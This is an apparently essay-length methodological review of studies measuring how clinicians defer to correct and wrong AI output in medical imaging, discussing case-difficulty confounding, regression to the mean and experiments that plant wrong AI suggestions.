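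Povyakalo and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and they chose the groups after seeing the data. A group chosen because it has the largest apparent loss will show a loss even if the variation is random, and the confidence intervals do not account for this. Other types of model showed the same pattern, but they were fitted to the same readings. Povyakalo and colleagues also report the observed change for only two of the four combinations of readers and cancers.

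The analysis shows at most that the tool's effect varied with case difficulty and reader skill, and it leaves open whether deference to wrong output was the reason. Wrong output could explain the 14.5-point loss, since the tool correctly prompted 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones. (These add up to 41, although the paper elsewhere counts 45 correctly prompted cancers.) But the change was not significant among either the correctly prompted cancers or the rest, and the fitted models put the largest loss among the correctly prompted ones. In that group, the most skilled reader's estimated chance of recalling a moderately hard cancer fell from 71% to 28%. That estimate deserves little trust, because only one reader had a skill score above 0.75.

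Regression to the mean could also have produced part of the result. Suppose that every case in a study is equally hard, with a true error rate of 30%, and that ten unaided readers read each one. By chance, about 15% of the cases will get five or more wrong answers, and the investigators will label these "hard". The unaided error rate on them averages 54%. If the readers then reread all the cases with an AI that they ignore, their error rate on the "hard" cases returns to 30%, so the AI appears to have raised accuracy on those cases by 24 points and slightly lowered it on the rest.

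Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, showed how large this illusion can be in real data. To test whether weaker radiologists gain more from AI, they had 140 radiologists estimate the probability of various findings on chest X-rays. When they used the same cases to measure the radiologists' skill and the AI's effect, each extra point of unaided error was associated with an apparent gain of 0.36 points from the AI, a highly significant result. When they used separate cases for each measurement, the relationship was no longer significant. The same remedy works for case difficulty if results from half of the unaided readers are used to identify the hard cases and results from the other half serve as the baseline for the AI's effect.

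In the 2013 analysis, luck should have had little influence on the difficulty scores, because each rests on about 50 readers. Any influence would also have made the tool look helpful on hard cancers, the opposite of what Povyakalo and colleagues found. Selecting the six readers with the best unaided scores is more of a problem, because they had probably been somewhat lucky in that round. Without prompts they recalled 40.4% of the harder cancers, against 29.3% for everyone else. If this 11-point lead was pure luck, it would have vanished in a second round with or without prompts, which would account for roughly three quarters of the 14.5-point fall.

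Povyakalo and colleagues thought regression to the mean was unimportant because readers' skill scores did not correlate significantly with their sensitivity. However, the p-value was 0.08, so a correlation large enough to matter is still quite possible.

### What a case effect removes

Many reader studies analyse their results with a mixed model that includes a "random effect" for each case. This effect raises or lowers the modelled odds of a correct answer on that case by an amount estimated from the readings. Whether it fully accounts for case difficulty depends on the comparison.

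If readers see each case both with and without AI, each case is compared with itself, so its difficulty cancels out. The random effect then serves mainly to keep ten readings of one scan from being counted as readings of ten different scans.

Random case effects do not separate difficulty from deference when AI-right and AI-wrong cases are compared among aided readings. The AI normally gives one output per case, so each case is always in one group or the other. Readers do badly on the AI-wrong cases, which could reflect the AI's errors or the difficulty of those cases. A model that treats the random effects as unrelated to whether the AI was right attributes the average difference to the AI's errors, but shared difficulty violates that assumption. Giving every case its own fixed constant would not solve the problem, because the constants would absorb all the differences between cases and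 leave nothing from which to estimate the effect of a wrong output.

Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, made the first kind of comparison. Eleven pathologists classified 80 slides as one of two types of liver cancer. They read every slide both with and without AI, at least two weeks apart, and had AI for half of the slides in each session. Their average accuracy rose only slightly, from 89.8% without AI to 91.4% with it. The team also fitted separate mixed models for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Assistance multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3 (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 7.8) when the AI was right and by 0.25 (0.13 to 0.51) when it was wrong.

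The second figure is an odds ratio for the loss of accuracy on the same case. It corresponds to a pathologist's accuracy falling from 95% to 83% on an easy slide and from 60% to about 28% on a hard one. The models also adjusted for tumour grade as a proxy for difficulty, since high-grade tumours have lost many of the features that identify them. Each slide served as its own control, so adjusting for grade had little left to correct.

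Kiani and colleagues also suggest that the pathologists relied more on the AI when slides were difficult. On grade 3 tumours, accuracy was 76% unaided and 31% when the AI was wrong, while on lower grades it was 92% and 65%. These comparisons are weaker than the odds ratios because the unaided figures cover all slides of that grade, whereas the aided ones cover only slides the AI got wrong, which may be harder than others of the same grade. Some of each drop in accuracy could therefore still be due to case difficulty.

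Their AI judged only one or more small areas of the slide, which the pathologist chose and uploaded, so it could be right for one pathologist and wrong for another on the same slide. Comparing those pathologists would match them on the slide's difficulty, but their choice of area helps to determine the AI's answer. A pathologist who has misunderstood a slide may upload a misleading area, so that her error and the AI's have the same cause. Kiani and colleagues raise the possibility that pathologists took less care over the areas they uploaded when the diagnosis was obvious, which would have the opposite effect of producing AI errors on easy slides.

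In the study of hoarseness, Hou and colleagues tested whether the AI's effect differed between the cases it got right and those it got wrong. Each clinician judged 25 patients unaided. One or two weeks later, the clinicians saw the same patients again, along with their own first answer and the AI's, and could change their minds. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to 70.0% on the cases the AI got right and fell from 38.6% to 29.9% on those it got wrong. The gap in accuracy between the two groups of cases was therefore 40.1 points after clinicians saw the AI's answers. Of this, 16.6 points were already there when they worked unaided, 14.8 were the gain on cases the AI got right, and 8.7 were the loss on cases it got wrong.

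Their mixed model gave an interaction odds ratio of 3.86. The card with the AI's answer multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by a factor almost four times as high when the AI was right as when it was wrong. The raw percentages give a ratio of about 2.8, but odds ratios from mixed models, which apply to a given reader and patient, tend to be more extreme. Because the interaction compares changes in accuracy, the patients' baseline difficulty cancels out. Like the aided gap, though, the interaction can't separate the benefit of correct AI answers from the harm of wrong ones.

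Every clinician did the unaided round first, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the AI's help from the benefit of thinking again. Thinking again might explain some of the gain, but it is harder to see why it would make clinicians less accurate on the patients the AI got wrong.

### Were the AI's mistakes as hard to catch as the radiologists'?

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* seems to provide evidence against deference. In this French study, four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women. They saw boxes that either an AI or one of five other radiologists had drawn around suspicious areas, and could accept or dismiss these boxes or add their own. The researchers randomized who read each case first and whether the second reader was told who that was.

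Overall, the final decision was correct less often when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a human did (85.0%). The result reversed when the researchers adjusted for whether the first reader had been correct. The odds of a correct final decision were then 2.14 times as high after an AI read as after a human one (the abstract gives about 2.05). They concluded that radiologists were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from an AI as one from a colleague.

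That conclusion holds only if the two sets of wrong opinions were equally easy to recognise as wrong. Random assignment made the overall comparison fair, because the AI and the radiologists went first on similar cases. But the cases that the AI got wrong and those that the radiologists got wrong were not assigned at random, so they may not be comparable. The statistical model adjusted for breast density, which is a crude measure of how hard a particular mistake is to see.

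The AI's mistakes were probably easier to catch. Reading alone, it raised false alarms on 28.5% of normal cases, compared with 15.5% for the average radiologist. Across both kinds of first reader, second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). A first reader that raises more false alarms will therefore have a larger share of its errors corrected.

Many of the AI's false alarms also seem to be ones that few radiologists would raise. Of its 304 false marks, 33 were on large calcium deposits, which are usually harmless, and 23 were on tissue where the reviewers found nothing unusual. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms about large deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses. The researchers did not sort the radiologists' false alarms this way, but the radiologists' errors were presumably more like the AI's false alarms about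 masses. A fairly small difference in correction rates would produce the headline result, since correcting 50% of one set of errors and 33% of another gives an odds ratio of 2.

The model also has a single term for the AI's effect, whether the first read was right or wrong. Second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked and none that a radiologist had correctly marked. They may have trusted the AI less than they trusted radiologists, which would help when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. A single term averages these two effects, so they can't be estimated separately.

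The researchers could make a fairer comparison with their existing data. Four second readers saw each case, so some breasts will have had a wrong AI read for one of them and an equally wrong human read for another. If second readers still overturned the AI more often on those breasts, it would be much less likely that they did so because its mistakes were easier to spot. Case difficulty doesn't confound the effect of disclosing the first reader's identity, because disclosure was randomized. Telling second readers whether the first reader was AI or human raised the proportion of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%.

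### Images made to be equally hard

Matching is much easier if the investigators make the cases themselves. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, generated square images of 2,500 coloured dots and presented them as tissue samples. Participants diagnosed an invented disease, "Lindsay Syndrome", by judging whether each sample had more dark or light cells. An image with 40% dark and 60% light cells is as far from an even split as one with 60% dark and 40% light, so the two should be equally hard.

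Vicente and Matute randomly assigned participants to work with or without a label, supposedly from an AI, that read "positive" or "negative". The label was wrong on every 40/60 image and right on all the others. For half of the participants a dark majority meant disease, and for the other half a light majority did, so a general tendency to answer "positive" could not explain the results. The table gives the error rates for the first part of each experiment.

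| Experiment | Group | Errors on 60/40 images (label right) | Errors on 40/60 images (label wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (169 students) | No labels | 3% | 6% |
| | Labels | 1% | 19% |
| 2 (199 people online) | No labels | 2% | 6% |
| | Labels | 0% | 35% |
| 3 (197 people online) | No labels | 4% | 7% |
| | Labels | 1% | 37% |

(For the first experiment, the text of the paper gives slightly higher figures for the 40/60 images, equivalent to 7% and 22%.)

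The match was slightly imperfect, as people without labels made 3 or 4 points more errors on the 40/60 images in every experiment, perhaps because dark cells stand out more. Among people with labels, the gap was 18, 35 and 36 points in the three experiments. Difficulty therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap, and nearly all the rest is same-case loss (13, 29 and 30 points). People followed the label even though most of them could have seen that it was wrong. In the second experiment, 58% of those with labels said afterwards that they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

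The images could be matched this closely because they differed in only one respect and the participants didn't have to be clinicians. Real scans can't be matched this closely. The AI's errors also followed a simple rule, and Vicente and Matute found that participants kept following it after the labels were removed. In the third experiment, each group switched conditions halfway through. Those who started without labels got 7% of the 40/60 images wrong, then 37% once the labels appeared. Those who started with labels got 37% wrong, and still got 33% wrong without them.

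A researcher who looked only at the second group would conclude that the labels lowered accuracy by 4 points, when the first group shows a drop of 30. The unaided error rate of 33% would also make the 40/60 images look hard, although people who had never seen the labels found them easy. The two halves ran back to back without a washout period, and clinicians reading varied scans weeks apart would probably carry over less. But readers who have already worked with an AI may have learned some of its mistakes, in which case their unaided errors no longer measure case difficulty alone.

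## Experiments that plant wrong AI output

Vicente and Matute used a fictitious AI in their experiments, so they could put a wrong label on any image. Other investigators have planted wrong output in clinical cases shown to clinicians, either by writing the output themselves or by altering what a real system produced. They can therefore place errors on easy cases as well as hard ones, whereas a real AI's errors tend to fall on hard cases.

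If investigators assign wrong output at random, hard cases are no more likely than easy ones to get it. If they choose the cases by hand, they may pick subtle ones, where a wrong answer looks more plausible, and so confound AI error with difficulty again. Or they may pick obvious cases, to show that wrong output can make readers abandon a diagnosis they would certainly have made unaided. Unaided readers would then do better on the wrong-output cases than on the rest, and the difference in aided accuracy between the two groups would understate the AI's influence.

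Choosing at random which cases get wrong AI output balances difficulty only on average. In the earlier example of 80 easy and 20 hard cases, the AI's 12 natural errors produced an unaided gap of 18.6 points. If investigators pick 12 cases at random instead, the gap will typically be around 4 points in either direction, because the 12 will often include slightly too many or too few hard cases. Drawing a new 12 for each reader helps, but recruiting more readers doesn't if they all get wrong output on the same 12.

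Investigators have used three main designs, and each estimates a different quantity.

| Design | What the investigators compare | What they estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of wrong outputs | Some cases with right output, other cases with wrong output | Aided gap |
| Fixed set plus an unaided reading | The wrong-output cases with and without AI | Same-case loss |
| Two versions of every case | Each case with right output and with wrong output | Advice effect |

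### Twelve wrong suggestions among forty mammograms

In the best-known planted-error experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded a fixed set of 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Grades 1 and 2 mean benign, 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer, and 3 falls in between. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

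| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Aided gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |

Later writers often treat these gaps as the effect of wrong advice. Sánchez writes that accuracy "fell" from 79.7% to 19.8%, and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* adds that the underlying images were identical. The images behind the two percentages would be identical only if each mammogram had appeared with a right suggestion for some readers and a wrong one for others. Dratsch and colleagues' abstract describes a set of 40 mammograms, 12 of which had a wrong suggestion. If so, the two percentages come from different mammograms. "Identical" may just mean that all 27 radiologists saw the same set.

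Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that Dratsch and colleagues also listed the lack of an unaided reading as a limitation. Sánchez credits the study with strong internal validity, partly because it compares each reader with herself. That comparison controls for differences in skill between readers, but not for differences in difficulty between the 12 mammograms and the other 28.

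The share of the 60 points that difficulty could explain depends on how the researchers picked the 12 mammograms, which they do not state in the abstract. Suppose they picked at random and difficulty varied as much as possible, with half of the 40 mammograms so easy that every unaided reader would get them right and half so hard that every reader would get them wrong. A random draw would then produce an unaided gap of nearly 60 points less than once in a thousand times, so the suggestions must account for most of the gap. If the researchers picked the 12 by hand, this calculation does not limit how much of the gap difficulty could explain.

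The inexperienced radiologists had been reading mammograms for five months on average and the very experienced ones for almost eleven years, yet the two groups scored about the same when the suggestions were right. The suggestions may have raised the beginners to the experts' level. But the gap between the groups would also be small on easy mammograms and larger on hard ones, so the same pattern would appear if the 12 cases with wrong suggestions were hard, whether by chance or by design.

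The direction of the errors is more informative. When the suggested grade was too high, the inexperienced radiologists shifted towards it more than the others did, with an average bias score of 4.0 against 2.4 and 1.2. A beginner who merely found a mammogram difficult could have erred either way. (Even this isn't conclusive, because investigators who want a believable wrong suggestion may choose the very grade that readers would have picked by mistake.)

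I think deference probably accounts for a large part of the gap, but the design can't measure how much. That part would also include some benefit, since correct suggestions presumably helped. Some of the deference was also reasonable given what readers knew. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the inexperienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2 out of 10. Someone who believes this and has just seen the system get ten out of ten right should usually take its advice.

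### Adding an unaided reading

Between September 2020 and January 2022, a team in Rhode Island had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays with and without AI. Half of the X-rays showed biopsy-confirmed lung cancer. For each X-ray, the radiologists decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They read the full set four times, with an average of almost four months between sessions.

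The first session had no AI. In the other three, "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and the experimenter also read the word aloud over a video link. One of the researchers had made up all of these outputs, labeling four of the cancers normal, eight of the healthy chests abnormal, and the other 78 correctly.

The three AI sessions differed in what the experimenter told the radiologists about the AI's result and in how the result was displayed. In one session, the experimenter said the result would stay in the patient's file. In another, the experimenter said it would be deleted. In the third, the experimenter again said it would stay in the file, and a box marked the suspicious area whenever the output was "Abnormal". The team analysed data from five of the six readers.

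| Session | Cancers missed (4 cases called normal) | False alarms (8 cases called abnormal) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Accuracy on the same cases fell by 18 to 30 points for the cancers and 29 to 35 points for the healthy chests. These percentages must be estimates from the team's statistical model, because five readers and four cancers make 20 readings, which can only give multiples of 5%. A rise from 2.7% to 33.0% amounts to about six more misses in those 20 readings, and the confidence interval for the 33.0% is 21.5% to 46.9%.

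The session without AI always came first, as in Taib and colleagues' mammogram study, so something else might have changed between it and the later ones. That is much less of a problem here, because a general drift can't produce errors that follow the AI's output in both directions. Radiologists who had grown stricter about ordering scans would have missed more cancers but raised fewer false alarms. These radiologists missed more cancers and raised more false alarms when the output was wrong, and they did better when it was right.

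The team acknowledges that, for the wrong outputs, it chose cases radiologists were likely to get right on their own. It argues that readers are harder to mislead on such cases, so the effect in clinics should be larger. The unaided readings fit the team's description of the four cancers, which readers almost never missed, but not of the eight healthy chests, for which readers ordered a needless scan about half the time.

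That difference allows a rough check on whether readers defer more when cases are hard. Unaided readers were right 97% of the time on the four cancers and 49% of the time on the eight healthy chests. In the session with the largest effect, accuracy fell by 30 points on the cancers, or 31% of the unaided level, and by 35 points on the healthy chests, or 71%. We would expect this if readers follow the AI mainly where their own evidence is weak. However, the two groups also differ in the kind of error. Ordering an unnecessary CT scan is a much smaller mistake than missing a cancer, and radiologists may accept a false alarm more readily for that reason alone.

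The radiologists also raised slightly more false alarms when they thought the AI's result would stay in the file than when they thought it would be deleted (86.0% against 80.5%, p = 0.03). The X-ray, the output and presumably the radiologist's opinion of both were the same in the two sessions, so the extra false alarms look like self-protection. The team varied the order of these two sessions between readers, so comparing them is fairer than comparing either with the unaided session.

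The effect of the boxes is harder to interpret. Readers missed fewer of the four cancers in the session with boxes than in the matching session without them (20.7% against 33.0%, p = 0.04). But the output for these four cancers was "Normal", and boxes appeared only when it was "Abnormal", so readers saw the same display for them in both sessions. The team suggests that boxes on other X-rays saved readers some effort, leaving them more for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same cancers for the fourth time.

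### Shifting a real AI's output by one grade

In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026), six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with a grade suggested by a real AI, and then with the grade plus a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. The sessions were at least a month apart. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the suggested grades up or down by one, an error small enough to be believable.

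The AI output was altered for 60 of the 200 mammograms (30%), so the six radiologists made 360 readings of altered output in each AI session. In half of these readings they saw the AI's grade before giving their own, and in the other half they gave their own first and could then revise it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports that when the AI's grade came first, the radiologists followed the altered grade in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%), which the researchers call the rate of automation bias.

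The 36.1% is not adjusted for readers who would have chosen the same wrong grade without AI. It therefore mixes what Cusacovich and colleagues, writing about family doctors, called adoption and error concordance. The researchers could separate the two because all six radiologists had already read the same 60 mammograms without AI.

Unaided readers were right on 86.2% of the mammograms whose AI output the researchers left alone. If they were just as accurate on the mammograms with altered output, they would have misread about 14% of those anyway. Even if every one of those mistakes matched the altered grade, they would explain only 14 of the 36 points, and at least 22 would be deference. The 22-point estimate could be too high if "accuracy" here means telling benign from malignant, because radiologists disagree about the exact grade more often than about whether a case is malignant.

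The readings in which radiologists answered first need no such correction. In 61 of 180 (33.9%), a radiologist gave a correct grade, saw the altered one and switched to it. This measures deference almost directly, although a few radiologists might have changed their minds on a second look anyway. The 180 also include readings in which the first answer was already wrong, so the radiologist had no correct grade to abandon. If 86.2% of the first answers were correct, the radiologists abandoned about 39% of those correct answers.

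The researchers shifted the AI's own grade, which was not always right. Where it was one too low, raising it by one would have corrected it, and a radiologist who followed the altered grade would have been right. Such cases are presumably rare, but investigators who alter real output need to check the altered version against the reference standard before they call it an error.

With heatmaps, the two rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. AuntMinnieEurope presents this as evidence that explanations protect readers. However, the heatmap session came last, as the session with boxes did in Rhode Island, and readers had already seen every mammogram twice. The reduction also looks smaller after statistical adjustment, with an odds ratio for automation bias of 0.56, compared with 0.38 from the raw counts.

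The least experienced pair of radiologists followed the altered grades in 41.7% of the readings in which they saw the AI's grade first, and the most experienced pair did so in 30.0%. Each pair did 60 such readings, so the difference is seven readings, with two radiologists in each group.

### Right output for some readers, wrong output for others

Investigators can prepare two versions of each case, one with correct AI output and one with wrong output, and randomly assign which version each reader sees. Whatever makes the case hard is present in both versions, so it can't explain a difference in readers' accuracy between them.

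Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, planted wrong AI estimates of cancer risk in reports on 15 invented breast cases. Five cases were benign, five malignant and five in between. Two radiologists specified a diagnosis for each case, ChatGPT wrote a short report to fit it, and the radiologists checked the report. Each report gave a patient history, described a mammogram or ultrasound, and ended with the AI's risk estimate and a sentence interpreting it. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points.

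The researchers put the cases into two survey forms, with each case showing the right estimate on one form and the wrong estimate on the other. Each of 20 radiology residents received one form at random, so nobody saw a case twice and the study needed no washout period. The published counts imply that each case had ten answers with the right estimate and ten with the wrong one.

This arrangement also accounts for differences in skill between residents. Each resident saw right estimates on about half of the cases and wrong ones on the rest, so an unusually good resident raised both averages. Researchers can also use statistical models to compare each case with itself.

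The table shows how often residents chose the correct next step for the patient, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

| Residents | Right estimate | Wrong estimate | Advice effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (20) | 84.0% | 67.3% | 17 points |
| Early in training (10) | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32 points |
| Advanced (10) | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1 point |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall effect runs from 7 to 27 points. For the advanced residents it runs from −9 to 11, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate effect on them.

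The 32-point difference for early-stage residents is harder to attribute to case difficulty than any other planted-error result so far. But it doesn't show how much harm the wrong estimates did, because no resident worked without an estimate. If early-stage residents would have been right 75% of the time by themselves, nearly all of the 32 points are harm. If they would have been right 50% of the time, the wrong estimates lowered their accuracy by only 5 points and the right ones raised it by 27.

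Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also count any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, which overstates the bias. In their study, early-stage residents chose the wrong next step in 41 of 75 answers when the AI's estimate was wrong, but also in 17 of 75 when it was right, so some of the 41 would have been wrong whatever the AI had suggested.

The effect on early-stage residents was 44 points for malignant cases, 28 for benign ones and 24 for those in between. These residents found the in-between cases hardest, with only 64% correct even when the estimate was right, so the pattern is the reverse of what we would expect if readers defer most on hard cases. Each percentage is based on only 25 answers, so the pattern could easily be due to chance. The planted errors may also have been smaller on the in-between cases, since an estimate that starts near 50% can be shifted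 by at most about 50 points.

The researchers conclude that residents judge independently when they grade a lesion but defer to the AI when they decide what to do next. They report that residents who graded a case correctly despite wrong advice took the AI's wrong next step 19.4% of the time, whereas a wrong grade with the correct next step occurred in 4.3% of evaluations. These figures conflict with other results in the paper. When the AI's estimates were wrong, residents gave 93 correct grades and chose 101 correct next steps. If 19.4% of the 93 correct grades led to the wrong step, at most 75 led to the correct one. At least 26 of the 101 correct steps must then have followed a wrong grade, which is 17% of the 150 evaluations, not 4.3%. Wrong advice had a larger effect on next steps (17 percentage points) than on grades (11 points), but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

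Oddly, wrong AI output had almost no effect on residents in their fourth or fifth year, while Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists, with almost eleven years of mammography experience, showed a gap of 37 points. Case difficulty may explain part of that gap, and the form of the cases probably matters too. A resident who reads that a mass has irregular edges has been given the finding and can tell that a low risk estimate doesn't fit it. A radiologist looking at a mammogram has to decide whether the edges are irregular, and the AI's opinion may change what she thinks she sees.

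### Rotating right, wrong and no output

A third survey form would have let Dusunceli Atman and colleagues split the advice effect into benefit and harm. In a hypothetical study, investigators divide 30 cases into three blocks and assign readers at random to three groups:

| Cases | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Right output | Wrong output | No output |
| 11–20 | Wrong output | No output | Right output |
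| 21–30 | No output | Right output | Wrong output |

Every case appears under all three conditions, and every reader works under all three, but no reader sees a case twice. The investigators can then calculate the gain, the same-case loss and the advice effect from the same 30 cases.

This design needs more readers than one with a fixed set, because only a third of the readers see each version of each case. Another drawback is that half of the AI outputs that readers see are wrong. Investigators can lower this share by adding cases that have right output for everyone and leaving them out of the main comparison.

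Readers should also see the cases in different orders. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study, everyone read the same 15 mammograms in the same sequence. Readers may have been more tired by the end, or may have changed their minds about the AI, so their responses to two equally hard mammograms could differ because of when they saw them. Comparisons between the study's groups, some of which first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both, are still fair because the order was the same for all of them.

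Rotation doesn't remove another kind of carry-over. A reader who catches one wrong output may distrust the next, even if it is right. Sánchez describes a randomised trial whose design could reveal this. Forty-four physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult a language model whenever they liked. The researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases for one group and left the advice unaltered for the other. The group given the errors reasoned less accurately.

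Physicians were assigned at random and all worked on the same six cases, so case difficulty can't explain the result. If the unaltered advice was right, the difference between groups on the three altered cases estimates the advice effect. On the other three cases, both groups could get the same kind of advice, so any difference there would show that errors on one case had affected how physicians treated the next. An average over all six cases would mix the two effects. It would also include physicians who never consulted the model on a given case and so never saw the error. The result therefore measures the effect of having the faulty tool available, which is smaller than the effect of reading its advice.

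Sánchez notes that the trial doesn't show whether the course helped, because no untrained physicians took part. To find that out, researchers would have to assign the training at random as well.

The same method can test whether readers defer to AI in particular or to advice in general. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues labelled some human-written advice as coming from an AI. Accuracy was significantly worse when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried. The physicians seem to have been open to bad advice from any source. If the experiment had offered only "AI" advice, the problem would have looked specific to AI.

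### Deceiving the readers

Planting errors works only if readers take the AI output seriously. A radiologist who knows that the investigators have falsified some of the results will look for the false ones, which she has no reason to do at work. Most of these experiments therefore involve some deception.

The experiments deceive their readers to different degrees. Pesapane and colleagues used a real AI and did not disclose the changes they had made. Dratsch and colleagues presented readers with a system that only purported to be an AI. The pictures in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* show an interface that loads a mammogram, evaluates it and displays a heatmap that the user can switch off. The Rhode Island team used the most elaborate story. It told the radiologists that they were helping to evaluate several AI programs, a different one in each session, when there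 was no program. To make them try harder, it also said it would compare their performance with their colleagues', but it never did.

The experimenter told the Rhode Island radiologists that each program had an area under the ROC curve above 0.85. This was accurate, since the invented outputs scored 0.87. Investigators have good reason to be honest about accuracy even in a study that otherwise deceives its readers. If readers think the AI is more accurate than it is, they will follow it more than they should, and the overstated accuracy will cause part of the measured deference.

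Readers may not believe the cover story. One of the Rhode Island team's six radiologists said, when the team explained the deception at the end, that they had not fully believed it. This radiologist had guessed that the experimenter might be studying the radiologists' behaviour, and had also missed the instructions about keeping or deleting the result. The team left this reader out of the analysis.

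Excluding the sixth radiologist is defensible because the study tested how radiologists respond to an AI they believe in. But suspicious readers may also be more likely to resist wrong output, and excluding them would then make the average reader look more suggestible. If the sixth radiologist had ignored the AI completely, including him or her would have reduced the largest rise in missed cancers from 30 points to about 25. A study this small should report the result with and without the excluded reader.

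Investigators also need to distinguish a reader who suspects the experiment from one who notices that an output is wrong. Noticing errors is what clinicians are supposed to do, and excluding people for it would remove the very readers whom the AI failed to mislead. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues asked residents how confident they were in each estimate. Advanced residents gave right estimates a median of 5 out of 5 and wrong ones a median of 1, while early-stage residents gave them 4 and 3. The advanced residents evidently recognised most of the errors, but that doesn't mean they had guessed that someone had planted them. (Being asked to rate the AI on every case may itself have made the residents more critical of it.)

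Investigators have to ask readers what they believed about the AI before revealing the deception, because afterwards readers may claim to have known all along. They should also delay the reveal until every reader has finished, particularly if the readers work in the same department, because one who knows the AI was fake could tell the others and bias their readings.

Deception also limits what readers can consent to, so an ethics board has to approve it and investigators owe the readers an explanation at the end. That explanation may not be enough for trainees. Participants in Vicente and Matute's third experiment kept making the AI's mistakes after its labels were removed, and a resident who has accepted a dozen wrong grades could repeat some of those errors in the clinic. The debriefing should give the correct diagnosis for each planted error.

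## Whether planted errors predict the response to real ones

Planting errors at random removes the confounding with case difficulty, but it puts many errors on cases a real AI would usually get right. If readers defer more on some cases than on others, they may lose a different amount of accuracy to planted errors than they would to real ones.

Suppose that, in the invented set of 80 easy and 20 hard cases, deference to wrong output lowers readers' accuracy by 5 points on an easy case and 30 on a hard one. The AI's natural errors fall on 4 easy and 8 hard cases, so the average loss is (4 × 5 + 8 × 30) ÷ 12 = 21.7 points. The average loss would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 points for errors planted at random, and 5 points for errors planted only on easy cases. Each figure is correct for the cases it came from, but anyone who used the 10-point figure to predict the harm from the AI's real errors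 would underestimate it by more than half.

Investigators can correct for this if they measure the loss on easy and hard cases separately. A third of the real AI's errors fall on easy cases and two thirds on hard ones, and weighting the two losses by those shares gives 21.7 again. However, 12 errors planted at random will include only two or three hard cases on average, and about one draw in 17 will include none, so investigators should plant extra errors on hard cases. The correction also assumes that a planted error misleads readers as much as a natural error on an equally hard case.

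### More to lose on easy cases

The Rhode Island team argued that it had probably blunted the effect by planting its errors on X-rays that radiologists were likely to read correctly alone. Readers should indeed be harder to mislead on such cases, but they also have more correct answers to lose. If we ignore the occasional reader whom a wrong output happens to put right:

same-case loss = unaided accuracy × share of correct readers who switch

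In the invented example, 95% of readers get the easy case right alone and about 5% of them switch to the AI's wrong answer, so accuracy falls by about 5 points. On the hard case, 60% are right alone and half of them switch, so accuracy falls by 30 points. On a very hard case that only 20% get right alone, accuracy would fall by only 18 points even if 90% of those readers switched. The loss is therefore largest on moderately hard cases. If a real AI errs mostly on cases that nearly everyone gets wrong anyway, planted errors on easier cases could overstate the harm.

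Physicians' accuracy may have little room to fall on images that the AI gets wrong. In the chest X-ray study by Solomon and colleagues, physicians were right about a quarter of the time on such images, with or without the AI's help. The researchers suggest that clinicians therefore do not rely heavily on wrong predictions, but a physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have deferred without losing any accuracy.

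Two studies described earlier may show both effects. The Rhode Island radiologists lost at most 31% of their correct answers to planted misses, while the mammogram readers in the study by Taib and colleagues lost about 45% of theirs to natural misses. But the Rhode Island radiologists started with more correct answers, so the losses in percentage points were almost equal, at 30 and 32. This near match could easily be luck, because the studies covered different diseases and included only four planted misses and 14 natural ones.

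Wrong labels can also make people much less accurate on easy cases, as Vicente and Matute found with their dot images. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a later experiment of the same kind, in which a warning barely helped at first. People misclassified 32% of the wrongly labelled images with the warning and 35% without it, compared with 4% for people who saw no labels.

### Trust after an obvious mistake

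Errors on easy cases might also change how readers treat the AI afterwards. A radiologist who sees the software call an obvious tumour normal may stop trusting it, and later planted errors would then mislead her less than natural errors would.

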